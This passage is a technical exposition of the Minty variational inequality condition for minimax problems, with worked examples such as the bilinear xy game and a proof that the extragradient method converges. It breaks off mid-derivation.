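# The Minty variational inequality condition in nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems and last-iterate convergence

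## Minty

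## Minimax problems and the Minty inequality

A minimax problem is an optimization problem with two opposed variables. It has the form

min over x, max over y of f(x, y),

where x and y are vectors of real numbers and f is a differentiable function. One player picks x to make f small and the other picks y to make f large. Whatever the first player loses the second gains, so game theorists call the same object a two-player zero-sum game. The natural solution is a saddle point, a pair (x*, y*) at which neither player gains by moving alone.

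Classical theory treats functions that are convex in x (every chord of the graph lies on or above it) and concave in y (every chord lies on or below it). Some machine learning problems have neither property. In adversarial training, x holds the weights of a classifier and y holds small changes to its inputs, which an attacker picks to raise the error. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in 2014, x holds the weights of a generator network that produces artificial images or other samples, and y holds the weights of a discriminator network that is trained to distinguish those samples from real data. The function f measures how well the discriminator does this. Such problems are called nonconvex-nonconcave, which means that f need not be convex in x for every y, nor concave in y for every x (Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan, 2020, *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave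 Min-Max Optimization*).

No gradient method solves all nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems efficiently. Daskalakis and co-authors, cited by Diakonikolas and colleagues, showed that for problems with constraints, an algorithm that uses only values and gradients of f can need exponentially many of them, even to approximate a local solution. Any efficient guarantee therefore needs a further assumption about f, such as the Minty condition. This condition requires a single point z* = (x*, y*) that the players' gradient steps never point away from. Under it, the iterates themselves approach a stationary point for certain gradient methods, and f need not be convex.

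### The operator F and three gradient methods

Write z = (x, y) for the two variables together, and collect the partial gradients in one vector:

F(z) = (∇x f(x, y), −∇y f(x, y)).

A gradient points in the direction in which f rises fastest. The x-player moves along −∇x f to decrease f, while the y-player moves along +∇y f to increase it. Because of the minus sign in the second component of F, both players move along −F(z). F is an operator, which here means a rule that assigns a vector to every point.

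Without constraints, a stationary point is a point where F(z) = 0, so the residual ‖F(z)‖ measures progress even when the solutions are unknown. Being stationary is a weaker condition than being a saddle point. For example, f(x, y) = −x² is stationary at x = 0, which is the worst choice for the minimizing player.

Three methods recur in what follows. Each has a step size γ > 0.

| Method | Trial point | Real step |
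|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | none | z_{k+1} = z_k − γF(z_k) |
| Extragradient | z̄_k = z_k − γF(z_k) | z_{k+1} = z_k − γF(z̄_k) |
| Optimistic gradient | z̄_k = z_k − γF(z̄_{k−1}) | z_{k+1} = z_k − γF(z̄_k) |

The extragradient method takes a trial step from z_k, computes the gradient at the trial point, then uses that gradient to step from z_k again. This requires two gradient evaluations per iteration. The optimistic method needs only one because it builds its trial step from the gradient at the previous trial point. If x and y must stay inside a closed convex set Z, every update ends with a projection to the nearest point of Z.

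The step size γ depends on how fast F changes. F is L-Lipschitz if ‖F(z) − F(w)‖ ≤ L‖z − w‖ for all z and w. In the unconstrained extragradient method, the trial point lies at distance γ‖F(z_k)‖ from z_k, so F at the trial point differs from F(z_k) by at most γL‖F(z_k)‖. If γ < 1/L, this difference is smaller than ‖F(z_k)‖. With larger steps, F at the trial point may have little relation to F(z_k).

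### One inequality with F in two places

The theory rests on two inequalities that look almost alike. In both, z* is the candidate solution and z runs over all of Z:

- Stampacchia: ⟨F(z*), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for all z in Z.
- Minty: ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for all z in Z.

The bracket ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors form an acute angle, zero at a right angle and negative when the angle is obtuse. The Stampacchia inequality evaluates F only at the candidate z*, and holds when no feasible direction from z* forms an acute angle with −F(z*), the direction in which the players move. Without constraints, it is equivalent to F(z*) = 0, because setting z = z* − F(z*) makes the left side −‖F(z*)‖², and the inequality requires the left side to be nonnegative. With constraints, the gap max over z' of ⟨F(z), z − z'⟩ replaces the residual ‖F(z)‖, and it is zero exactly at Stampacchia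 solutions.

The Minty inequality evaluates F at every other point and never needs its value at the candidate. It is a statement about the whole landscape. Rewritten as ⟨−F(z), z* − z⟩ ≥ 0, it puts the players' direction of movement at no more than a right angle to the straight line towards z*, wherever they stand. Suppose the players follow the exact gradient flow dz/dt = −F(z), with infinitely small steps and no constraints. Then

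d/dt ½‖z − z*‖² = ⟨z − z*, dz/dt⟩ = −⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≤ 0,

so the distance to z* never grows. Finite steps are less forgiving. One step of gradient descent-ascent gives

‖z_{k+1} − z*‖² = ‖z_k − z*‖² − 2γ⟨F(z_k), z_k − z*⟩ + γ²‖F(z_k)‖².

The Minty inequality controls the middle term but not the last, which always pushes outwards. The look-ahead in extragradient exists to compensate for it.

For fixed z, the Minty inequality is linear in z*, so the candidates that satisfy it form a half-space. The Minty solutions are the candidates that satisfy it for every z, so they form a convex set, which may be empty. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* that at least one Stampacchia solution always exists if F is continuous and Z is convex, closed and bounded. However, the set of Stampacchia solutions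 need not be convex. The Minty condition is the assumption that at least one Minty solution exists.

### Minty's lemma and its missing converse

Minty's lemma connects the two inequalities: if F is continuous and Z is convex, every Minty solution is a Stampacchia solution. The proof, which Arefizadeh and Nedić (2025), in *On Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities*, write out in full, moves along a segment. Let z* be a Minty solution and z any point of Z. For 0 < t ≤ 1 the point z_t = z* + t(z − z*) lies in Z, because Z is convex. The Minty inequality at z_t reads

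⟨F(z_t), t(z − z*)⟩ ≥ 0.

We divide by t and let t go to 0. Then z_t converges to z*, so F(z_t) converges to F(z*) by continuity, and the inequality becomes ⟨F(z*), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0. Since z was arbitrary, z* is a Stampacchia solution.

The converse fails even in one dimension. Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Beyond Monotone Variational Inequalities*, give the example F(x) = −x on [−1, 1], which is the gradient of −x²/2. The Stampacchia solutions are −1, 0 and 1, but none is a Minty solution, because F(x)(x − z*) is negative somewhere on the interval for each of them. For z* = 0 it equals −x², which is negative for every x ≠ 0. For z* = 1 it equals x(1 − x), which is negative for x < 0, and by symmetry z* = −1 fails for x > 0. Both endpoints are global minimizers, but gradient descent moves toward each one only from points on its own side of 0.

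Every Minty solution of a minimax problem is a saddle point. Setting y = y* in the Minty inequality leaves ⟨∇x f(x, y*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0, so f(·, y*) never decreases as x moves away from x* in a straight line, and x* is a global minimizer of f(·, y*). Setting x = x* shows in the same way that y* is a global maximizer of f(x*, ·). Huang and Zhang prove this result for general two-player games. A game without a saddle point therefore cannot satisfy the Minty condition.

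The Minty condition does not rule out bad stationary points. Dang and Lan (2013) observe in *On the Convergence Properties of Non-Euclidean Extragradient Methods for Variational Inequalities* that in one dimension the condition requires F(x) ≤ 0 to the left of some x₀ and F(x) ≥ 0 to the right. The operator F(x) = x(x − 1)² satisfies this with x₀ = 0 but also has a zero at 1, where the underlying function has an inflection point. A method that starts at 1 stays there, so convergence theorems under the Minty condition guarantee convergence to a stationary point but not to z* itself.

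### From strongly monotone to Minty

The Minty condition is the weakest of four conditions, each of which implies the next. F is monotone if ⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ 0 for all z and w, and strongly monotone if the same product is at least μ‖z − w‖² for some μ > 0. For a minimax problem on a convex set, F is monotone exactly when f is convex in x and concave in y, because the interaction between x and y enters the product twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving only the curvature of f in x and in y separately.

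The function f = x²/2 + xy − y²/2 gives F(z) = (x + y, y − x). The inner product ⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ equals ‖z − w‖², so F is strongly monotone with μ = 1. Without the squared terms, f = xy and F(z) = (y, −x). The inner product is then zero for every pair z, w, so F is monotone but not strongly monotone.

An operator F is pseudomonotone if ⟨F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ 0 implies ⟨F(z), z − w⟩ ≥ 0. For example, minimizing x²/(1 + x²) is a minimax problem whose objective does not depend on y. Its operator F(x) = 2x/(1 + x²)² rises from x = 0 to x ≈ 0.58 and then decays towards zero, so it is not monotone. But F(x) always has the same sign as x, so F is pseudomonotone.

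Give the second player a copy of the same function and pseudomonotonicity breaks too. For

f(x, y) = x²/(1 + x²) − y²/(1 + y²)

the operator is F(z) = (h(x), h(y)) with h(t) = 2t/(1 + t²)². The origin is a Minty solution, since x·h(x) + y·h(y) is never negative. Now compare w = (2, 1) with z = (1, 2). Here F(w) = (0.16, 0.5) and F(z) = (0.5, 0.16), and z − w = (−1, 1). The first product is 0.34 and the second is −0.34, so the implication fails. Khanh and Lara (2026), in *On Star Monotone Operators*, use this very operator, as the gradient of a sum, to separate the Minty condition from the classical ones.

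Strongly monotone operators are monotone by definition. If F is monotone and ⟨F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ 0, then ⟨F(z), z − w⟩ ≥ ⟨F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ 0, so F is pseudomonotone. If F is pseudomonotone and w is a Stampacchia solution, then ⟨F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ 0 for every z, so ⟨F(z), z − w⟩ ≥ 0 for every z, which is the Minty inequality at w. This last implication requires a Stampacchia solution to exist. For example, f(x, y) = x on the whole plane gives the constant operator F = (1, 0), which is monotone but has no Stampacchia or Minty solution.

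Quasimonotonicity, a common relaxation that requires the implication only when the premise is strict, neither implies the Minty condition nor follows from it. Khanh and Lara note that F(x) = −|x| on the real line is quasimonotone but not a Minty problem, while the two-copy example above is a Minty problem but not quasimonotone.

### Which minimax problems qualify

Diakonikolas and colleagues list quasiconvex-concave and starconvex-concave problems among those with a Minty solution. Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018) also include the quasiconvex-concave family in *Optimistic Mirror Descent in Saddle-Point Problems*. Both classes need to be treated carefully.

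Star-convexity relaxes convexity by drawing chords only to one fixed point. Suppose f(·, y) is star-convex about the same x* for every y, f is concave in y, and (x*, y*) is a saddle point. Star-convexity gives ⟨∇x f, x − x*⟩ ≥ f(x, y) − f(x*, y). Concavity gives −⟨∇y f, y − y*⟩ ≥ f(x, y*) − f(x, y). Add the two and f(x, y) cancels:

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ f(x, y*) − f(x*, y) ≥ 0,

where the last step is the definition of a saddle point. The important words are "the same x* for every y".

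A function is quasiconvex if each of its sublevel sets (the points where it is at most c) is convex. For minimization alone this nearly settles the matter: the gradient at x never makes an acute angle with the direction to a point where f is lower or equal. A global minimizer x* is such a point, so ⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0. With a second player the argument breaks, because x* minimizes f(·, y*) and need not minimize f(·, y) for any other y. A small counterexample is

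f(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)/(3 − 2p), with p and q in [0, 1],

where the first player minimizes over p. For fixed q, f is monotone in p and hence quasiconvex, and for fixed p it is linear in q. The only Stampacchia solution is (½, ½), which by Minty's lemma makes it the only possible Minty solution. At (1, 0), however, F = (−4, −2) and z − z* = (½, −½), so the product is −2 + 1 = −1. The first player's push away from ½ outweighs the second player's push towards it. The point (½, ½) is also a saddle point, so even a game with a saddle point and this much structure can violate the Minty condition.

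### Where the condition comes from, and its names

Variational inequalities grew out of a mechanics problem about an elastic body resting on a rigid surface, which Antonio Signorini posed in 1959 and Gaetano Fichera solved in 1963. Guido Stampacchia coined the term soon afterwards. Anagnostides and colleagues trace the Minty inequality to a 1967 paper by George Minty. Sibony and Martinet published early algorithms for variational inequalities in 1970, and in 1976 Korpelevich introduced the extragradient method and proved that it converges for monotone problems.

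Later authors noticed that such convergence proofs use monotonicity only at a solution. Khanh and Lara note that Solodov and Svaiter assumed the Minty inequality itself, without naming it, in their work on projection methods. Dang and Lan called problems that satisfy the inequality "generalized monotone" and showed that the gap reached by extragradient methods after k iterations shrinks like 1/√k.

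Machine learning renewed interest in the condition. Zhou, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2017), in *On the convergence of mirror descent beyond stochastic convex programming*, called it "variational coherence" for minimization problems, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues extended "coherence" to minimax problems, motivated by GANs. The same idea is also called "variational stability" and "star-monotone", the latter because the inequality links every point to one center, like the rays of a star. *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022) uses "star-monotone" alongside the weak Minty condition, which allows a violation proportional to ‖F(z)‖².

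These names refer to slightly different conditions. Dang and Lan ask every Stampacchia solution to satisfy the Minty inequality, and Zhou and colleagues at first ask it of every minimizer. This excludes their own example, the function ½x₁²x₂² on the square [−1, 1]², whose minimizers form a cross along the two axes. The origin is a Minty solution, but the minimizer (1, 0) is not, because the inner product in the inequality is −⅛ at (¼, 1). The set of Minty solutions is always convex, so it cannot be the whole cross. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a weaker version, in which one minimizer satisfies the inequality everywhere and the others only nearby. *On the modes of convergence of Stochastic Optimistic Mirror Descent* (2019) adopts the corresponding definition for saddle points. The Minty condition itself requires only that one point satisfy the inequality everywhere.

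### Last, best and average iterate

An algorithm that runs for k steps produces a sequence of points, and a theorem may concern any of three outputs. The last iterate is the final point z_k. The best iterate is the point with the smallest residual so far. The average iterate, also called the ergodic average, is the mean of the points so far, sometimes weighted by the step sizes.

If F is monotone, then ⟨F(w), z_k − w⟩ ≤ ⟨F(z_k), z_k − w⟩ for every feasible w. Standard proofs bound the average of the right-hand side over the run. The left-hand side is linear in z_k, so its average equals its value at the average iterate. The average iterate must therefore nearly satisfy the Minty inequality and, if F is continuous, approach a solution.

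Without monotonicity, the first of these inequalities can fail, and the average is then no longer guaranteed to approximate a solution. In the cross-shaped example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both minimizers, but their midpoint is not. Zhou and colleagues and Mertikopoulos and colleagues therefore analyze the last iterate instead. The last iterate is also of practical interest in the monotone case, where it often performs much better than the average even though most theory covers averages, according to *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026).

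## The game f(x,y) = xy: the condition holds with equality

The game f(x, y) = xy, with one real number for each player and no constraints, satisfies the Minty condition, and yet plain gradient descent-ascent moves away from its solution. The game is convex-concave, so nonconvexity has nothing to do with the failure. Its operator is F(z) = (y, −x), which vanishes only at the origin, and the origin is the only saddle point. The Minty inequality at z* = 0 becomes an equality:

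⟨F(z), z⟩ = y·x − x·y = 0 for every z.

The players' direction −F(z) is therefore always at a right angle to the line from z to the solution at the origin. Under the exact gradient flow, their distance to the origin stays constant, so they circle it forever.

The game is also a very simple GAN. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), Gidel, Berard and colleagues take a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator scores samples instead of classifying them, and make both networks linear. The training objective is then bilinear, and they study xy as its one-dimensional version.

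### Three methods with step 0.5

Writing the point (x, y) as the complex number w = x + iy shortens the calculation. The direction −F(z) = (−y, x) is then iw, which is w rotated by a quarter turn. Each method multiplies w by fixed complex numbers, and their moduli give the change in distance to the solution. The players start at (1, 0), at distance 1.

Gradient descent-ascent computes w_{k+1} = (1 + iγ)w_k. The modulus of 1 + iγ is √(1 + γ²), which is √1.25 ≈ 1.118 for γ = 0.5. The first step goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), and every step rotates the iterate by about 27 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by about 1.118.

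Extragradient first computes the trial point (1 + iγ)w_k, then steps from w_k again:

w_{k+1} = w_k + iγ(1 + iγ)w_k = (1 − γ² + iγ)w_k.

The squared modulus is (1 − γ²)² + γ² = 1 − γ² + γ⁴. For γ = 0.5 this is 0.8125, so each step multiplies the distance by about 0.901. The first step goes from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.5).

The optimistic method has memory, so one number does not describe it. Its state is the pair (w_k, w̄_{k−1}), the current point and the previous trial point, and one iteration multiplies this pair by a 2×2 matrix whose eigenvalues solve

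λ² − (1 + 2iγ)λ + iγ = 0.

At γ = 0.5 the discriminant 1 − 4γ² is zero, so λ = (1 + i)/2 is a double root, with modulus 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. In real coordinates the conjugate (1 − i)/2 is also a double root. The general characteristic equation in Zhang and Yu (2019), *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, gives the same two double roots. A double root adds a factor that grows with k. If the first trial step uses the gradient at the starting point, the solution is w_k = λ^{k−1}(λ + k/4), so after 100 steps the distance from the origin is about 36 times 0.707¹⁰⁰.

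| Method | Factor per step | Distance after 100 steps | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | 1.118 | about 70,000 | 100 |
| Extragradient | 0.901 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.707 in the long run | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 101 |

The step 0.5 favors the optimistic method because it is the best step for that method on this game. Extragradient does best at γ ≈ 0.71, where each iteration multiplies the distance to the solution by 0.866. The exact conditions that Zhang and Yu derive show that the optimistic method converges only for γ below 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, while extragradient converges for every γ below 1. With small steps the two methods are nearly identical, and both multiply the squared distance by about 1 − γ² per iteration.

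Averaging the iterates of gradient descent-ascent does not make them converge here. The mean of the first 100 points lies about 1,400 from the origin, because the last few points dominate it. The classical guarantees for averages assume bounded gradients or a bounded set, and this game has neither. If the players instead move in turn, with y using the new x, the quantity x² + y² − γxy stays exactly constant, so the iterates stay on an ellipse. Gidel and colleagues prove that these alternating iterates stay bounded without converging, while their average approaches the origin.

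### Why looking ahead turns rotation into contraction

For this game F(F(z)) = −z, since two quarter turns make a half turn. F is linear, so its value at the trial point z̄ = z − γF(z) is

F(z̄) = F(z) − γF(F(z)) = F(z) + γz.

The update step of extragradient therefore moves z to z − γF(z) − γ²z. This is the same sideways move as in gradient descent-ascent, plus a pull of size γ²‖z‖ towards the origin. In units of ‖z‖², the sideways move adds γ² to the squared distance from the origin, and the pull removes 2γ² − γ⁴. The squared distance therefore falls by γ² − γ⁴, which is positive exactly when γ < 1.

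How far ahead must a method look? Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2026), in *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction*, analyze a family of idealized methods that answers this. The method with parameter n takes its gradient at the point z_k + n(z_{k+1} − z_k), which is n steps ahead. On xy, their formula says that one step multiplies the squared distance by

(1 + (n − 1)²γ²) / (1 + n²γ²).

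With n = 0 the method is gradient descent-ascent, and the factor is 1 + γ². With n = ½ it uses the gradient at the midpoint of the step, the factor is 1, and the players stay on the same circle. With n = 1 it uses the gradient at the next point, and the factor is 1/(1 + γ²), so the distance shrinks by the same ratio that it grows under gradient descent-ascent.

The method with n = 1 is the implicit or proximal point method. It is usually impractical because each step requires solving an equation for the next point. Extragradient uses the trial point in its place. Gidel and colleagues point out that the two methods agree closely for small steps. The implicit method's squared factor is 1/(1 + γ²) = 1 − γ² + γ⁴ − …, and extragradient's is the first three terms of this series. At γ = 0.5 the squared factors are 0.8 and 0.8125.

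When gradients arrive late, extrapolating more than one step ahead can speed up convergence. Fujimoto and colleagues study bilinear games in which each gradient reaches the players m steps after they need it. Up to constants, their optimistic method converges at a rate of exp(−t/m⁵) when it extrapolates one step ahead and exp(−t/(m² log m)) when it extrapolates m/2 + 1 steps ahead. The second rate is faster mainly because the longer extrapolation allows larger step sizes.

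### Strict and null coherence

Mertikopoulos and colleagues call a problem coherent if its saddle points are exactly its Minty solutions. It is strictly coherent if the Minty inequality is strict at every point that is not a saddle point, and null-coherent if the inequality is an equality everywhere. Every strictly convex-concave problem is strictly coherent, and every bilinear game with a saddle point in the interior of its feasible set, including xy, is null-coherent. Some problems are neither. If the minimizing player in xy also controls a number u and f becomes xy + u²/2, then ⟨F(z), z⟩ = u², which is positive when u ≠ 0 but zero whenever u = 0, even at points that are not saddle points.

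Their result concerns mirror descent, a gradient method that measures distance with a Bregman divergence D(z*, z), a distance-like quantity built from a strongly convex function. If that function is half the squared Euclidean norm, the method is ordinary projected gradient descent-ascent. If it is negative entropy, the method multiplies probabilities by exponentials of the gradients and rescales them.

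Under strict coherence, mirror descent converges to a solution almost surely (with probability 1, since the theorem allows random errors in the gradients) if the step sizes have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, as steps proportional to 1/k do. Under null coherence, the expected divergence from every solution never decreases. The proof of the second half is one line. With exact gradients,

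D(z*, z_{k+1}) = D(z*, z_k) + D(z_k, z_{k+1}) − γ_k⟨F(z_k), z_k − z*⟩.

Null coherence makes the last term zero, and the middle term is never negative.

This identity holds only if the boundary of the feasible set does not cut the step short. Entropy steps satisfy this condition because they keep all probabilities positive, but steps with Euclidean projection may not. For xy on the square [−1, 1]², a step of 0.5 from the corner (1, 1) leads to (0.5, 1.5), and the projection moves this point to (0.5, 1), which is closer to the origin than the corner. The iterates still cannot converge to the origin, because every step that stays inside the square moves away from it.

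Shrinking the steps does not help either. With γ_k = 0.5/k, the distance from the origin never falls, and it grows by only 21% over the infinite run. The angles the players turn through sum to infinity, so they keep circling the origin.

A little curvature changes this. For

f(x, y) = εx²/2 + xy − εy²/2

the inner product ⟨F(z), z⟩ is ε‖z‖², and one step of gradient descent-ascent multiplies the squared distance by (1 − εγ)² + γ². This is below 1 exactly when γ < 2ε/(1 + ε²). For ε = 0.1 the step must stay below about 0.2, and as ε goes to 0 the allowed step vanishes. Steps that shrink towards zero eventually fall below any such bound, which is why the theorem can cover all strictly coherent problems without knowing how strict they are.

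The Minty condition alone therefore does not make plain gradient descent-ascent converge. Either the inequality must be strict away from the solutions or the method must include a look-ahead step. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that the extragradient version of mirror descent converges in every coherent problem, including null-coherent ones, if F is L-Lipschitz and the steps are small enough. In the Euclidean case, the steps must stay below 1/L. For xy, L = 1, so this agrees with the limit γ < 1 found by hand. The general proof comes with the next game.

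### Other step-size schedules

A better schedule of step sizes might make single steps work, but Yao, Jolaoso and colleagues (2026), in *Primal Methods for Constrained Variational Inequalities*, prove a negative result for one family of methods. Instead of projecting onto the feasible set, these "primal" methods solve a small quadratic program at each step to find the velocity closest to −F(z) among those that do not violate the active constraints to first order. A parameter α sets how strongly a violated constraint pulls the iterate back.

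The test problem is the rotation field F(x, y) = (−y, x) on the unit disk, which is the xy game with the players' roles exchanged. The field is tangent to circles around the center, so −F(z) never points out of the disk and the quadratic program returns it unchanged. Each iteration is then a plain gradient step, which multiplies the distance to the center by √(1 + γ_k²). For every start other than the center and every sequence of steps between 0 and ½, the iterates either do not converge or converge to a point at least as far from the center as the start. The gap at z equals ‖z‖ here, so it never falls below its initial value.

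The theorem is narrower than its label, "universal failure", suggests. It covers only α = 0, one step size for both players, and unprojected iterates, which may leave the disk. The restriction to α = 0 matters little because no constraint is active inside the disk, so a positive α changes nothing there and the iterates still cannot settle at the center. The argument also does not need the upper limit of ½ on γ, since √(1 + γ²) is at least 1 for every real γ. Yao and colleagues note that the theorem does not cover extragradient versions, which converge geometrically on the same field.

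The single step size is essential, however. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, give the players separate steps α_k and β_k. On xy, each update multiplies areas in the plane by 1 + α_kβ_k. A method that brings every starting point to the origin must shrink areas, so no schedule with nonnegative steps, or with α_k = β_k, can work. Constant steps also fail, even if one is negative. Some schedules do converge if the steps vary over time, differ between the players and are sometimes negative.

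Their simplest schedule pairs two updates. The first uses a step size of h for x and −h for y, so y moves backwards, and the second swaps the signs. On xy the sideways movements cancel, and the pair sends (x, y) to ((1 − h²)x, (1 − h²)y). With h = 0.5, 100 updates reduce the distance to the solution to about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is smaller than the distance extragradient reaches with twice as many gradients. With h = 1 the players reach the solution after two updates.

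This does not contradict Yao and colleagues, because the schedule relies on z splitting into a minimizing and a maximizing part, which a general variational inequality does not have. Shugart and Altschuler also report that this version fails once the gradients are nonlinear. A randomized variant converges on smooth convex-concave problems, though their guarantee there is for the best iterate.

### Harmonic games

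Null coherence has a counterpart in games with many players. A finite game is harmonic if, at every combination of actions, a weighted sum of the changes in loss from all single-player deviations is zero. Two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability are harmonic, but harmonic games need not be zero-sum, and their operators are generally neither linear nor monotone. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, use an equivalent description from earlier work: there are positive weights m_i, one per player, and an interior point w′ such that

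Σ_i m_i⟨G_i(w), w_i − w′_i⟩ = 0 for all w,

where w_i is player i's mixed strategy and G_i is the gradient of that player's loss. If all the weights are equal, this is null coherence for a many-player game.

The three methods behave much as they do on xy. Each player uses follow-the-regularized-leader, picking the strategy that would have done best against all past gradients, with a penalty such as entropy that keeps it away from the boundary. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the last iterates of the optimistic and extragradient versions converge to an equilibrium. The Bregman divergence shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of exp(−cη²t), where η is a small constant step size, t is the number of steps and c depends on the game, which must meet a mild regularity condition. They also prove that the plain version moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate in harmonic games where each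 player's loss is a sum of two-player interactions, but only as long as the iterates stay within a fixed divergence of the equilibrium.

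## A polynomial game that satisfies the condition without convexity

The game xy satisfies the Minty condition because it is convex-concave. Mertikopoulos and colleagues give a game that satisfies the condition although it is not convex-concave:

f(x, y) = (x⁴y² + x² + 1)(x²y⁴ − y² + 1), with x and y in [−1, 1].

The only saddle point is the origin, where f = 1. For some values of x, f has several separate peaks in y. At x = 1, with s = y², f = s³ + s² − s + 2, which equals 2 at y = 0, falls to about 1.81 at y² = 1/3 and rises to 3 at y = ±1. So f ≥ 2 only at y = 0 and where |y| is at least about 0.79. This set is not convex, so f is not even quasiconcave in y.

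The Minty inequality at the origin concerns ⟨F(z), z⟩ = x·∂f/∂x − y·∂f/∂y, which works out to

2x²(1 + x²y²)(x²y⁴ − y² + 1) + 2y²(1 − x²y²)(x⁴y² + x² + 1).

On the square, x² and y² are at most 1, so every factor is nonnegative and the inequality holds. Multiplying out f gives a shorter formula. The operation x·∂/∂x − y·∂/∂y multiplies the monomial xᵃyᵇ by a − b, and

f = x⁶y⁶ + x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − x²y² + x² − y² + 1,

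so every term with equal powers of x and y drops out. That includes x⁶y⁶, which produces most of the curvature near the corners. What remains is

⟨F(z), z⟩ = 2(x² + y²) + 2x²y²(x² − y²).

The second term can be negative, but on the square it cancels at most about 17% of the first, with the worst case at y = ±1 and x² = √2 − 1. Hence ⟨F(z), z⟩ ≥ σ‖z‖² with σ = 4(√2 − 1) ≈ 1.66. This bound is much stronger than the Minty inequality, and it implies that the game is strictly coherent.

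The inequality applies to both players jointly. At the corner (1, 1), the maximizing player's gradient is 8 and points away from the solution, while the minimizing player's gradient is 12 and pushes x back towards 0, so the inner product is 12 − 8 = 4. The maximizing player can move away from the origin, but on the square the minimizing player's pull towards it is always stronger.

The condition also depends on the restriction to the square. At (1, 2), the formula gives 10 − 24 = −14, so the origin is not a Minty solution on the whole plane.

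This game is not concave in y, but it is convex in x for every y because the second derivative in x, 30x⁴y⁶ + 12x²y² + 2y⁴ − 2y² + 2, is at least 1.5. Combining two copies with the roles exchanged gives a game that is neither convex nor concave. The first player minimizes f(x, y) − f(v, u) over x and u, while the second maximizes it over y and v. The origin remains a Minty solution because the inner product in the Minty condition is the sum of those for the two copies, both of which are nonnegative.

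The opening figure of the same paper shows a different game, f(x, y) = (x − ½)(y − ½) + ⅓exp(−(x − ¼)² − (y − ¾)²), on which plain mirror descent spirals outwards and the extragradient version converges. The game has a stationary point near (0.40, 0.60), but f curves downwards in x there, so the minimizing player is at a local maximum. The point is therefore not a Minty solution, and the figure does not illustrate the paper's theorem.

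### The extragradient proof

Leave the constraints aside for now and suppose that F is L-Lipschitz on the whole space and has a Minty solution z*. Write z for the current point, z̄ = z − γF(z) for the trial point and z⁺ = z − γF(z̄) for the next point. Expanding the square gives

‖z⁺ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2γ⟨F(z̄), z − z*⟩ + γ²‖F(z̄)‖².

The inner product pairs the gradient at z̄ with the position z, so the Minty inequality does not apply to it directly. But z = z̄ + γF(z), and therefore

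⟨F(z̄), z − z*⟩ = ⟨F(z̄), z̄ − z*⟩ + γ⟨F(z̄), F(z)⟩ ≥ γ⟨F(z̄), F(z)⟩.

The last step is the Minty inequality at the trial point, and the proof uses it nowhere else. Substituting this bound and completing the square leaves

‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² + γ²‖F(z̄) − F(z)‖² − γ²‖F(z)‖².

Lipschitz continuity now enters, also once. The trial point lies at distance γ‖F(z)‖ from z, so ‖F(z̄) − F(z)‖ ≤ γL‖F(z)‖, and

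‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − γ²(1 − γ²L²)‖F(z)‖².

For every γ < 1/L, the distance to z* shrinks unless z is stationary. On xy, where L = 1 and ‖F(z)‖ = ‖z‖, the inequality gives exactly the decrease γ² − γ⁴ found by hand, so it cannot be improved in general.

The factor γ²(1 − γ²L²) is largest at γ = 1/(√2·L), where it equals 1/(4L²). Adding the inequalities for steps 0 to K makes the distances telescope:

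‖F(z_0)‖² + … + ‖F(z_K)‖² ≤ 4L²‖z_0 − z*‖².

The smallest of K + 1 numbers is at most their mean, so the best iterate satisfies

min over k ≤ K of ‖F(z_k)‖ ≤ 2L‖z_0 − z*‖/√(K + 1).

The algorithm doesn't use z*, and it already computes F(z_k) at every step, so recording the best iterate requires no extra evaluations of F. The tail of the sum from K/2 to K goes to zero, so √K times the best residual also goes to zero, which is slightly stronger than the stated rate.

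The assumptions need to hold only near the solution. The iterates stay within R = ‖z_0 − z*‖ of z*, and each trial point lies within 2R because F(z*) = 0 and γ < 1/L. Diakonikolas and colleagues also remark that local assumptions are enough for their variant of extragradient, which takes a real step half as long as the trial step in order to tolerate some violation of the inequality. In the polynomial game, if the method starts within ½ of the origin, every point it visits lies in the unit disk, which is inside the square, so it needs no projection.

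### What monotonicity would add

Monotonicity is a condition on F at every pair of points, while the Minty inequality only relates each point to z*. The proof above only compares trial points with z*, so it does not need the stronger condition of monotonicity.

The stronger property would improve the conclusion in two ways. It would allow the argument to replace z* by an arbitrary point w, which is how the classical 1/K rate for the averaged iterate arises. It would also stop the residual from growing. To see this, apply monotonicity to the consecutive iterates z and z⁺. Since z⁺ − z = −γF(z̄), it gives

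⟨F(z⁺) − F(z), F(z̄)⟩ ≤ 0.

The points z⁺ and z̄ differ by γ(F(z) − F(z̄)), so Lipschitz continuity gives

‖F(z⁺) − F(z̄)‖² ≤ γ²L²‖F(z) − F(z̄)‖².

Expand both squares and use the first inequality:

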